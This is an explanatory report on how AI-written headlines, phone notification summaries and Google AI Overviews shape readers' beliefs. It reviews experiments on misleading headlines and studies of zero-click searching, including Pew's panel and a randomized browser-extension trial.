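# How AI-written headlines, opening lines and summaries shape what readers believe

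## What counts as the top of a text, and where AI now writes it

Google Discover, the story feed in Google's smartphone app, ran the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" over a link to an article in the technology magazine PCMag. PCMag had reported the opposite, and an AI system at Google had written the headline, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

Headlines were sometimes wrong long before AI, but for most of the history of news, someone at the publication wrote the words at the top of a story. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, now write a good share of those words, including the answer above the links on a Google results page, the headline in a news feed, and the line on a locked phone that summarizes a stack of alerts. We need a few terms to judge whether such a line misleads people and how much that matters.

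### The parts of the top

A top line is any text that a reader sees before the body, which is the rest of the article or the source pages that a summary covers. Headlines, opening lines, summaries, notifications and search overviews are all top lines, though they serve different purposes.

A headline is the few words above an article. It summarises the article for people who will read nothing else and advertises it to people who might read on. These purposes conflict, because a headline that gives away the whole story leaves little reason to open the article, while a writer who mainly wants clicks may withhold or exaggerate the central fact. For example, "Council votes to close two libraries" summarises the story, while "You won't believe what the council just did" only advertises it.

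The lede (journalists' spelling of "lead") is the opening sentence or paragraph of a news story. News writers put the main point there and follow it with details in decreasing order of importance, a convention called the inverted pyramid. This lets editors cut a story from the bottom and lets readers stop at any point with the most important part. Someone who stops after the lede of a well-built news story is reading it as the writer intended, and stopping early does harm only if the top is wrong or lopsided. Magazine features often open with a scene or a joke, so their first paragraph is a poor guide to the rest.

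A summary is a shortened version of a text that stands apart from the body, like the abstract of a scientific paper. Some people read it instead of the body, and others use it to decide whether to read on. A notification is a short message that an app sends to a phone's lock screen, partly to inform the owner and partly to get them to open the app. News organisations often send just a headline. A notification summary is even shorter. Software on the phone condenses one or more alerts into a line or two.

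In a search overview, a model answers a search query using several web pages and links to them. Google's version, AI Overviews, usually appears above the ordinary links. Because an overview has several sources, checking it takes longer than checking a headline against its article. Researchers call it a zero-click search when the user opens none of the results.

Fidelity is how closely a top line keeps to what its source supports, including its scope and certainty. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in forty men, the headline "Drug lowers blood pressure" widens the scope. If the researchers wrote that the drug may help, "Drug helps" raises the certainty. Researchers often measure fidelity by splitting a summary into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. "The council voted on Tuesday to close two libraries" contains at least three: the council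 voted for closures, the vote was on Tuesday, and the number of libraries is two.

### What first words can do to a reader

Primacy is the tendency to remember and rely on what one read first. If one person reads that a new mayor cut hospital waiting times, then that the mayor overspent the budget, and another reads the same facts in reverse order, the first person will tend to think better of the mayor. Anchoring is the related tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information and adjust too little afterwards, and it is easiest to see with numbers. A reader who sees "400 jobs at risk" at the top of an article, and learns eight paragraphs later that the firm has not settled on a figure, will probably still guess something near 400.

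Framing changes the emphasis, the tone or the choice of what to mention without changing the facts. "Nine in ten patients survive the operation" and "One in ten patients dies in the operation" report the same result but leave different impressions. A framed line can be entirely accurate, so a fidelity test will not catch it.

Continued influence is the effect a misleading statement still has after someone has corrected it. Suppose an alert blames a restaurant for an outbreak of food poisoning and the next day's alert clears it. Some people who read and believed both will still feel uneasy about eating there. A bad headline may therefore do harm even if the article under it is accurate.

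Experimenters put sizes on these effects by comparing groups. They show a text to one group, chosen at random, and withhold it from another, then ask everyone the same question. The belief shift is the average difference between the groups' answers. Say people rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100, and those who read an AI summary average 54 against 50 for those who did not. The belief shift is 4 points. Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, so researchers often divide the shift by the spread of the answers (the standard deviation) to get an effect size, which they write as d. With a spread of 20 points,

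d = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2,

which researchers usually call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who read the summary score above the average of those who did not. With no effect it would be 50%.

The placement effect is the part of a belief shift that comes from where a text appears on the page. The summary might have moved people by the same 4 points from the bottom of the page, simply because it was persuasive. Measuring the placement effect takes an experiment that keeps the wording fixed and moves the text, for instance by putting the same paragraph above the links for one group and below them for another. If the experimenters make everyone read everything, the groups differ only in reading order. That leaves out skipping, and on a real page much of a top line's advantage may be that people read it at all.

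### How a model produces a top line

Google designed its systems to show an AI overview where they predict some benefit over ordinary search results and have high confidence in the answer, according to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). The company tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. Google does not publish the exact criteria, so Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) inferred them in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by running 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and recording the results.

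If the answer is yes, a model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time, a step Google's guide for website owners calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a weedy lawn, the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from the search index for these queries. A version of Google's Gemini model, customised for Search, writes one answer from the fetched text and attaches links to supporting pages. Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation. It bases the answer on current pages, while a chatbot without search relies on patterns learned in training.

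Google puts its AI overview above the other search results, though sometimes below advertisements. It hides the end of a long overview behind a "Show more" button, so the overview has its own top, the part readers see without clicking.

Fan-out makes overviews harder to check. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites that overviews cited did not appear in the first page of results for the same search. They infer that Google selects sources for overviews by a mechanism separate from its ranking. Fan-out alone could produce the mismatch, though, because the extra pages rank for queries the user never typed. In either case, a reader who checks an overview by scanning the links below it will miss many of the pages it came from. The method also reduces invented claims but does not eliminate them. Google's 2025 document presents overviews as generally free of the "hallucinations" of other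 language models, while *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google's help page for users, warns that they "can and will make mistakes".

Notification summaries are written from much less text. On iPhones, Apple's in-house language model condenses the alerts that apps send, as heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* describes. An editor has already cut the story to a sentence for the alert, and the model shortens that sentence again without the article. The feature, part of Apple Intelligence, relies on the phone's own chip, which is why it needed an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 16 model with 8 gigabytes of memory, according to Gadget Hacks. A model that fits on a phone is far smaller than the ones Google runs in data centres.

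A headline rewriter works from either one article or a cluster of articles. In early 2026, Google tested the single-article kind in its ordinary search results. According to 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*, the aim was to find text on a page that would make a useful title. Google told CJR that it wanted titles to match the user's query better, and that in one case a language model had generated the new headline from text on the article page. The company called the experiment small and had no plans to roll it out.

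Google Discover puts its own headline over a topic that several publishers have covered. Google told 9to5Google that this headline reflects a range of sites and does not rewrite any one article's headline. That defence is weaker than it looks because, as CJR pointed out, these headlines often link to just one story. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) also complains that the items look so much like normal news stories that readers may blame the publisher for a bad title.

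Whatever the product, the model has to leave out most of the material. Ten words cannot cover everything in an 800-word article, and choosing what to include frames the story even if every word is accurate.

### Who sees these lines, and who words them

AI Overviews has by far the widest reach. Google began it as an opt-in experiment in May 2023 and opened it to users in the United States a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). Google counted more than a billion users in March 2025. By May 2026 it had over 2.5 billion a month, according to a speech by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers in conversation, had passed a billion users.

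A monthly user count is a loose measure of exposure, since a person who saw one overview all month counts the same as a person who sees ten a day. Xu and colleagues came closer by finding that Google showed an overview on 13.7% of their searches, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The rate was much lower on politically sensitive topics. The 13.7% is probably not a good estimate for all searches, because the sample came from Google's list of trending queries in the United States, which lean towards the current events on which Google limits overviews. The gap between questions and other searches seems more reliable. It may also mean that less experienced searchers, who are more likely to type a full question, get more of their answers from a model.

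The product has changed since they measured it. By July 2026 Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, as Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes traditional search as merging with both.

Discover has gone further in the same direction. In June, Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, reported that Google had sporadically started to replace publishers' links with AI-written posts, each with about two sentences of summary followed by the logos of the publishers it drew on. One post, about Jennifer Lopez's appearance at an Ariana Grande concert, grouped 14 publishers. The search director at the newspaper group Reach, who spotted it, could open a link to only one of them. By September, Google was testing a "Dive deeper" button that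 opens an AI overview of the topic instead of the article, according to Sharma (2026), in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*. On November 30, Southern (2026), in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About*, described an internal Google roadmap for a feed that could brief users on events without any published coverage. Google may never launch that feed, but if it does, some top lines will have no article underneath to check them against.

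Notification summaries must reach fewer people, since they require a recent enough device, a supported language and an owner who has turned on Apple Intelligence. Apple (2026) announced that Apple Intelligence will be available in more than a dozen languages in iOS 27, its phone software for fall 2026. Apple withdrew the summaries for news apps in January 2025 after complaints from the BBC and others (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025). It restored them in iOS 26 with a warning about errors and a label that, according to 9to5Mac, reads "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Google was more cautious with the equivalent feature on its Pixel 9 phone, which covers only text messages and is off by default, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*.

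The publisher still writes the headline and lede on its own site and the original wording of its alerts. Google writes the overview and the Discover topic headline, and publishers mainly control whether to take part. After pressure from the UK competition regulator, Google introduced a setting in mid-2026 that lets a publisher include or exclude its whole site from AI search features, with inclusion as the default. Rijo notes that controls for single pages are not due until March 2027. Neither setting lets a publisher correct a sentence that Google has written.

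People searching can slightly influence an AI answer by how they word the question, usually without noticing. Google conceded in a 2025 document that AI Mode may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" differently from "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but after each search they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only links. iPhone owners can switch summaries off app by app.

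On the iPhone, the reader's own device generates the summaries of alerts. No editor at the newspaper or Apple sees a summary before the reader does, and two phones with different stacks of alerts can summarize the same story differently. This makes errors hard to collect, and outsiders learn of them mostly from screenshots.

Judging how much harm the drone headline did requires knowing how many of the people who saw it read no further, since those who opened the PCMag article got the correct account. It also requires comparing the headline with its source, which is quick in this case but slow for an overview that draws on many pages, and then looking for slant that a comparison of facts would miss. Experiments are needed to find out whether lines like it change what people believe, and by how much. Their results then have to be scaled up to everyone who sees such lines, because without at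 least a rough total it is hard to say which remedies are worthwhile.

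## What headlines and opening lines do to people who read them

People who worry about headlines usually believe that many people read nothing else, that the headline changes what those who do read on take away from the article, and that a sentence has more effect at the top of a page than lower down. Any one of these beliefs could be true while the others were false, and they need different tests.

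Researchers can measure how many people read only the headline or opening lines without asking them what they believe. They compare the number who saw the headline with the number who opened the article or reached its end.

To test whether a headline changes what people take from an article, experimenters give everyone the same article under one of at least two headlines, assigned at random. They make sure everyone reads the article, then ask everyone the same questions. Because only the headlines differ, any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from them.

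To test whether a sentence's position affects readers (the placement effect), researchers have to move the sentence without rewording it. An experiment that compares two headlines, both at the top of the article, can't show how either would have affected readers elsewhere.

Most of the research keeps the article the same and varies the headline. It goes back at least to 1953, when Percy Tannenbaum reported that readers' perception of a news story could depend on its headline.

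### Two headlines over one article

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014), which later researchers often return to, reports two experiments on headlines that mislead without being false. In the first, 51 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia each read four articles, two factual and two opinion pieces.

*How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (Konnikova, 2014) describes two factual articles given to students. One reported that the burglary rate had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the decade, and its text made clear that the long-term fall was what mattered. Some students saw it under the headline "Downward trend in burglary rate" and others under "Number of burglaries going up". The other article, on deaths in natural disasters, was structured the same way. Both burglary headlines are true, so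 either would pass a fidelity test.

Each opinion piece presented the views of experts and of a person with much weaker credentials, and gave both sides space. In the piece on genetically modified food, quoted by the popular-science site Big Think, a group of national science academies explained that people had eaten these products for years with no substantiated harm. A spokeswoman for the fictional "Organic Food Science Australia" replied that the long-term effects were unknown. (Konnikova mistakenly places the scientist at the organic food company.) The headline was either "GM foods are safe" or "GM foods may pose long-term health risks". The other piece did the same with fluoride in drinking water.

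Students rated each article on five scales, such as interest and ease of reading. After the last article, they took a surprise six-question quiz. Some questions tested memory of the articles, while others asked for an inference, such as what would happen to the crime rate next year or how much genetically modified food would cost public health in future.

On the factual articles, students who had seen the misleading headline answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for those who had seen the fitting one, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*. But the misleading headline did not impair their inferences, and students predicted that burglary would fall whichever headline they had seen.

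With the opinion pieces, by contrast, the headline did not affect what students remembered, but it changed what they concluded. Students who read the headline about health risks predicted far higher public-health costs than the evidence in the article justified.

Konnikova's explanation is that readers noticed and corrected for the burglary headline because it clearly conflicted with the article, while the slant of the opinion headlines was too mild to notice. A simpler possible explanation is that the burglary article stated its conclusion, so students could repeat it when asked about next year's crime rate. The opinion pieces left readers to judge for themselves, which gave the headlines more room to influence them.

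With only two articles of each kind, the difference might also have more to do with the topics than with fact and opinion. Many people were already nervous about modified food and fluoride, but not about burglary statistics. The sample was also small, so the true gap in memory could be much smaller or larger than 12 points. An attempted replication with 138 college students and three articles found no difference in memory between accurate and misleading headlines, and found a shift in inferences on only one topic, stem cell research.

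The experiment also leaves open whether the bad headline hurt or the good one helped. "Downward trend in burglary rate" repeats the article's main point, so the students who saw it read that point twice. Telling the two effects apart would require another group who read the article without a headline.

### A headline about one person and a photograph of another

The second experiment tested a smaller mismatch. The team wrote sixteen crime reports, each with a "good" character, such as a victim, police officer or prosecutor, and a "bad" one, the culprit. Each report had a photograph of one of them, and its headline and opening paragraph were about either that person or the other. For example, a report on a killing might have a picture of the grandfather beside the headline "Grandfather killed in Thornlie" or "Man charged over Thornlie murder". The caption and text both made clear who was in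 the picture.

After reading the reports, 47 students rated the faces for attractiveness, trustworthiness, dominance and aggression. Later they sorted the faces into good and bad. Overall, they preferred the victims and prosecutors. But they rated a victim's face more negatively when the headline had been about the criminal, and a criminal's face more positively when the headline had been about the victim.

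No sentence in these reports was wrong, and no attentive reader could have mistaken the murdered man for the murderer. Still, readers' feelings about the headline carried over to the face pictured with it. Software that rewrites a headline but keeps the picture could create the same mismatch without anyone intending it.

Warning labels may have little effect on impressions like these. *The influence of fake news on face trait learning* examined how fake stories affect people's view of a face. In an experiment with 128 people, a "disputed" tag on the story had no significant effect on how participants rated the faces ten minutes later.

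### Exaggerated headlines and headlines that ask a question

Experiments on undergraduates reading invented articles provide only narrow evidence. Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane used real stories and much larger samples of American adults in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. They gave some people only the headline, which let them measure how much reading the article helps.

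The researchers began with a Cosmopolitan article headlined "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", which was based on research that had found a modest increase in risk. They edited the article to describe that research accurately and wrote two other headlines, one accurate and one phrased as a question. They then divided 629 people into six groups. Each group saw one of the three headlines, with or without the article. Three questions tested recognition (memory of what the article contained), and three tested comprehension (the ability to apply it to a new case).

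People who saw the exaggerated headline and then read the article recognised no more of its content than people who stopped at that headline. With the accurate headline, reading the article raised recognition by 0.73 of a point out of 3. This suggests that an exaggerated headline can cancel out what people would otherwise learn from a corrected article.

It did not hold up in their larger study, in which 1,674 people each saw one of three stories, on air pollution in London, on bitter tastes and antisocial personality, or on HIV in mice. The accurate headline on the HIV story was "Researchers eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice". In the exaggerated one, researchers had for the first time removed the virus "from the genomes of living animals", with no mention of the percentage or of mice. This time people learned a lot from the article whichever headline they saw. The table shows how many points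 lower, out of 3, readers of a misleading headline scored than readers of the accurate one. The figures for people who saw only the headline are calculated from the other differences in the paper.

| Test and type of headline | Headline only | Headline and article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition, exaggerated | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Recognition, question | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Comprehension, exaggerated | 0.61 | 0.17 |
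| Comprehension, question | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Scores varied by about one point from person to person, so the numbers in the table are close to effect sizes. The harm from a misleading headline is roughly d = 0.6 for people who read only the headline and roughly 0.2 for people who also read the article. Reading the article therefore removes more than half of the harm, and sometimes three-quarters. The remaining effect is small but probably real, although the 0.13 in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. People in the right-hand column were told to read the article and had a reason to pay attention, so the effect on someone skimming on a phone probably falls between the columns.

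Part of the gap exists because the accurate headlines were more informative. One true-or-false statement in the test was that city air pollution wipes out the benefits of exercise "for most people". The accurate headline specified people over 60, which nearly gave away the answer. Readers of a vague headline would have done badly on that question even if the headline had not misled them.

In both studies, the team also asked people how at risk they felt, for instance from white wine or time spent outdoors. Neither the headlines nor reading the article changed this, although people came away with a poorer understanding of the research.

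In a January 2016 experiment with 2,057 American adults, Engaging News Project's *Clickbait Headlines* compared question headlines with traditional headlines and with "forward-reference" headlines, which hint at a fact but withhold it. Readers had a worse opinion of the headline and the story when the headline was a question, but not when it was a forward reference.

### When sensational wording makes no difference

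*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* (Munger, Luca and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence against strong headline effects. Four groups read the same CNN Money report on the October jobs figures. Half of these readers saw a plain headline, either "Trump economic policies working" or "Trump economic policies not working". The other half saw a clickbait version that appealed to party feeling, such as "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" A fifth group read a sports story instead.

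None of the team's predictions about the clickbait came true in either of the two groups they tested. They had expected it to make people like the opposing party less, trust online news less and remember more of the article, because excitement tends to sharpen attention. They published these predictions and the code for testing them before collecting the data, so that they couldn't search the results for something that worked. One group was 1,608 people from Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. The other was 1,303 people who had clicked on a garish Facebook advertisement, recruited because the team thought such people were the most likely to fall for clickbait.

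Inattention does not explain this, because people who had read the jobs report generally answered far more questions about it than people who had read the sports story. The researchers raise a better objection to the Facebook result in their 2019 preprint. When participants had to click through to the article, 31% of the Facebook group dropped out, compared with 6% on Mechanical Turk. Those who left may have been the ones a loud headline would have affected.

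These null results conflict with Ecker's less than they seem to, because Munger's team changed how excitedly a headline made its claim, while Ecker's team changed the claim itself. "Trump policies working!" and "Trump economic policies working" point readers to the same thing in the jobs report, so readers have no reason to remember different parts of it. In an unplanned analysis, Munger and colleagues did see signs that the direction of a headline mattered. On Mechanical Turk, headlines favourable to Trump made Republicans warmer towards their own party and independents cooler towards it, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who read about sports. The plain and clickbait versions had about the same effect. The effect did not appear in the Facebook group, and the comparison cannot separate the headline from the jobs report beneath it, so the evidence is only suggestive.

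A smaller set of null results deserves less weight. In *Framing the News*, Smoak, Barideaux and Christ (2026) put positive, negative and neutral headlines on an article about censorship. The tone made no difference to how interesting, informative or biased readers found the article. But few people noticed the negative headline's tone, even though it included the words "slaughter" and "hurt". On a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), readers rated it 4.7 on average, against 5.5 for the positive headline. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about headlines whose tone readers do notice. In a second study with 143 students, people understood a negative article slightly better than a positive one when both had a positive headline. The researchers had not predicted this, and the pattern disappeared when they repeated the study with 191 people online.

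Sensational wording can also make a headline less believable at first. In *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025), Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues report five experiments in China on headlines that open with a word like "Shocking!" or "Warning!". In one, 503 people rated how much they believed headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain", with or without "Shocking!" in front, and they believed the sensational versions less. When the same people rated the headlines 54 days later without the opening word, the doubt had worn off. In the later experiments this took two weeks, and it happened even when people had read a full article under the headline, according to *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025). Both the drop in belief and the recovery were medium-sized.

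Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. A reader hears a claim along with a reason to distrust it, and some time later remembers the claim but no longer distrusts it. The usual explanation is that people forget the reason. Zhou's team tested this by showing some people the original headline again, including the word "Shocking!", before the second rating. Their belief had still risen, so forgetting cannot be the full explanation. Seeing a claim a second time may make it feel more familiar and therefore truer, whatever words come before it. The experiments used true health claims, and Petrova describes belief recovering from a low start. The phrase "eventually build belief" in her headline sounds more like a gain over plain wording, which would be a stronger result.

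Most headline experiments are far shorter than two weeks. Ecker, Munger and Carcioppolo all questioned readers in the same session as the reading, so they could not have detected an effect that grows or fades over days.

### What people search for next

Headlines may also influence what people search for next. Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025), in *The Power of Framing*, had 600 Americans use a search page modelled on Google News. Six times, each person typed a query, chose one of three headlines and typed another query. One group saw the top three results. For the other groups, a language model picked out headlines of a particular kind from the top 50, such as those about conflict, political strategy or a single event, and people saw the top three of that kind.

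People's next queries resembled the headline they had just chosen. The researchers attributed about 65% of the direction of a new query to the person's previous query and 35% to the headline. The 35% is probably too high, because someone interested in wildfires will both pick a wildfire headline and search for wildfires again, even if the headline has no influence. The random assignment of people to kinds of headline gives better evidence. After choosing headlines about conflict or strategy, people typed queries that were less closely related to what they had chosen. People who saw headlines about single events used more concrete words than those who saw headlines about broad trends.

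The comparison group got the top three results for their query, while the others got results with their assigned kind of headline, sometimes from far down the list, so they may have left because their results were less relevant. The influence of any one headline also faded with each new search, and repeatedly seeing the same kind of headline did not strengthen the effect.

### Why a headline would change what people take from an article

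Ecker and colleagues propose two causes. Readers fit the article to the interpretation the headline gave them, and they find it hard to revise a mistaken first idea even when the text contains what they need to correct it.

The burglary headline seems to have worked by directing attention, since students who had read that burglaries were going up were worse at recalling an article that was mostly about burglaries going down. Attention alone does not explain the results for the opinion pieces. Students remembered the science academies' statement equally well under either headline, but they seem to have given it less weight after the alarming one. The photograph results suggest more clearly that readers failed to revise a first impression, because the headline still affected the rating even though the caption identified the person.

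Other explanations of how clickbait works have little support. Munger's readers didn't remember more, as we would expect them to if clickbait worked by exciting people. Carcioppolo's team tested whether it makes people think less about the article by giving readers twenty boxes in which to list their thoughts. The number they filled was unrelated to the headline or to their scores.

A headline's effect seems to depend largely on whether the reader notices that it conflicts with the article. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Headline Is Trying to Manipulate You, And It’s Working* quotes the argument that people can correct a false impression once they see the need, but that a merely misleading headline often gives them no sign of it. If so, the drone headline in Google Discover was fairly harmless to anyone who opened the PCMag article, which contradicted it outright, but "Number of burglaries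 going up" is the kind of headline that can mislead even people who read the article.

*A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* reports experiments in which people tended to rely more on false information that a text stated outright than on false information it only implied, whether or not the researchers had tried to correct it. This is evidence against Konnikova's conclusion that subtle misinformation does more damage than the blatant kind. Her conclusion also rests on only two pairs of articles, which cannot support it. Outright falsehoods probably mislead more people to begin with, and the danger of subtle ones is that nobody corrects them.

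### Position, and the opening paragraph

In these experiments the headline always came first, so its effect might come from its position, its large type, or its looking like the publisher's own verdict on the story. Showing some people the headline after the article would help separate these explanations. If a headline works by guiding how people read the article, it should have no effect when they see it afterward.

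In 1972, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson tested whether people remember a passage better when they learn its topic first. People listened to a vague description of a household chore. Those told beforehand that it was about washing clothes recalled roughly twice as many of its ideas as those told afterwards, who did no better than people who were never told. But the passage was almost meaningless without its topic, while a news article makes sense without its headline, so the effect of learning the topic first is probably much smaller in news, though its size is still unknown.

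There is much less evidence on opening paragraphs than on headlines. Ecker's experiment with the photographs changed the opening paragraph and the headline at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Opening lines often share the headline's fault. In *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), the statistician Thomas Lumley complains of headlines and opening lines that are both far more extreme than the rest of the story. Big Think gives an example from the science writer Ben Goldacre. A newspaper reported that a strict diet on two days a week "cuts risk of breast cancer by 40 per cent", and its opening sentence repeated that the diet could prevent the disease. The researchers had measured hormones related to cancer, not cancer itself, which readers could learn from a quotation in paragraph 19.

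A placement experiment on that article would move the quotation from paragraph 19 to paragraph 2. If people could stop reading when they liked, many might never reach paragraph 19. Big Think notes that many people give up before the end of an article even in eye-tracking studies, where they sit in a laboratory with nothing else to do.

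## Measuring how many readers stop at the top

In the experiments by Carcioppolo and colleagues, a misleading headline did roughly three times as much damage to people who saw only the headline as to people who went on to read the article. The share of people who stop at the top therefore matters a lot, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can see whether a person clicked, but usually not whether the person read the headline or how far into the article they got.

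Researchers use four kinds of evidence to measure how many readers stop at the top. Platform logs cover millions of people, but companies tend to release only totals. Browsing panels use software to record the pages volunteers visit, so researchers can follow one person from a search to whatever came next, although they may have to guess what was on the screen. A browser extension can change the page for some people at random, so researchers know what caused any difference in clicks, but only a small and unusual group will install one. Surveys can reach anybody, on any device, but they depend on people remembering something they do many times a day without thinking.

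### Shares without clicks on Facebook

The best-known figure comes from *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024), which used platform log data to analyse more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the time people forwarded a link, they had not clicked on it. Publishers supplied the headlines and blurbs on those posts, so the habit is older than AI-written ones.

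Meta's *Private environment data tables* defines the measure as the number of users who shared a post containing a link but did not click it. The 75% is therefore a percentage of the people who shared a link. Most people who see a post never share it, and the figure doesn't cover them, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of people who see a headline read no further. The same tables count the users who viewed a post with the link and the users who clicked the link, and comparing those two numbers would give a better estimate of how many readers stop at the headline.

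Even as a measure of sharing unread articles, 75% could be too high. Someone who reads a story on a newspaper's own site and pastes the link into Facebook would probably be counted as sharing without clicking. Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, points out that people may also reshare something they already know, and that the researchers had only aggregated data and couldn't follow individuals. Meta suggests that the count might help to identify organised campaigns, whose members have no reason to read anything. The figure could also be too low, because a person who opens an article and closes it two seconds later counts as having clicked. According to Penn State, the sample covers only links that people in the United States had shared more than 100 times, so it provides little information about obscure local stories.

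People shared without clicking more often when the content was politically extreme or matched their own politics, which fits the researchers' view that people were reacting to the headline and blurb. Among 2,969 links that fact-checkers had rated false, conservatives accounted for 76.94% of the shares without clicks and liberals for 14.25%. The gap mostly reflects who shared the links, since at least three-quarters of the links came from conservative sites, and doesn't show that conservatives were less likely to click before sharing.

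### Tracking people through Google

The broadest measure for search is the share of all searches that end without a click. In the first four months of 2026 it was 68.01% in the United States, up from 60.45% in 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026), which describes an analysis by the research firm SparkToro. The analysts counted clicks on ordinary results, advertisements and Google's own services, such as Maps, but did not count follow-up searches as clicks. Someone who rephrased a question three times before finding a useful page could therefore have added several zero-click searches to the total.

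Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) compares what people did when a Google results page had an AI summary and when it didn't. It uses the browsing records of 900 American adults in a survey panel who had installed a tracking app. These people made 68,879 unique Google searches in March 2025. The researchers had the addresses of the pages people visited but not the pages themselves, so they ran every search again between April 7 and 17 and noted whether a summary appeared. They inferred clicks from the next address in each person's record, counting one if it matched a link on the first page of results or one of the first three sources in the summary.

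People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't measure the effect of the summary, because Google shows summaries more often on some kinds of search than on others. They appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words and on 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types the name of their bank probably sees no summary and will click through to the bank's website whatever else is on the page, while a person asking how long to boil an egg may never have wanted a website.

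Running the searches again weeks later introduced other errors. Some pages that had a summary in April had none in March, and vice versa. If these errors were unrelated to clicking, they would have made the gap between the two groups look smaller than it was. A result that someone clicked in March may also have dropped off the page by April, in which case the researchers would have recorded that person as leaving for some other site. The panel's click rates are therefore probably too low for both kinds of page.

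In a statement printed in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Google rejected the study, complaining of "flawed methodology" and a "skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic. It did not explain how the searches were skewed. The article also criticizes the mismatch between March and April, which is fair. It adds a weak criticism from a former Bing employee, that about 66,000 searches are a tiny fraction of the roughly 500 billion made on Google each month. The precision of a sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A better objection is that 900 people making about 77 searches each provide much less information than 68,879 people making one search each.

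Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately* quotes Aaron Smith of Pew telling the BBC that the findings broadly matched those of web analytics firms. But according to PPC Land, those firms also compared searches with and without overviews, or traffic before and after Google introduced them, so their results could be wrong for the same reason.

Google's head of search gave a longer reply in August 2025. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total organic clicks (clicks on unpaid results) had been "relatively stable" over the year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which the user does not quickly go back. Reid gave no figures for either claim. Both could be true alongside the panel's results, because total clicks can hold steady if people search more but click less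 per search. The reply therefore doesn't show how many people stop at an overview. Reid concedes that people who want a quick answer, such as the date of the next full moon, may not click further.

### Taking the overview away at random

Testing whether overviews cause people to click less requires removing them for a random group of people who would otherwise have seen them. Google could do this with millions of users. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did it from outside Google with a Chrome extension they built.

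Between January 7 and 27, 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and to use the computer for more than filling in surveys. The study's browser extension then checked the previous 20 days of browsing history and screened out anyone with fewer than 10 Google visits, 25 different websites or 10 active days. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 made it into the experiment. The researchers also dropped 19 people who rate search results for Google as paid work. They had planned for about 1,500 participants, according to their trial registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

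The extension left Google unchanged for a control group of 396 people. For another 374, it deleted each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. Participants earned a bonus for keeping the extension for two weeks. Afterwards, over 95% of the people in the control and hidden-overview groups said they had noticed no change in their searches or weren't sure.

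The researchers revised the paper in June 2026, and its main effects grew slightly. According to PPC Land's account of the revised version, the control and hidden-overview groups made 68,089 searches, about 41% of which triggered an overview. On searches that triggered one, people clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.62 times when the extension hid it. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the reduction as 39.8%. The share of these searches without any such click was 73% with the overview and 54% without it. The abstract reports this 19-percentage-point difference as a relative increase of 34.5% in zero-click searches.

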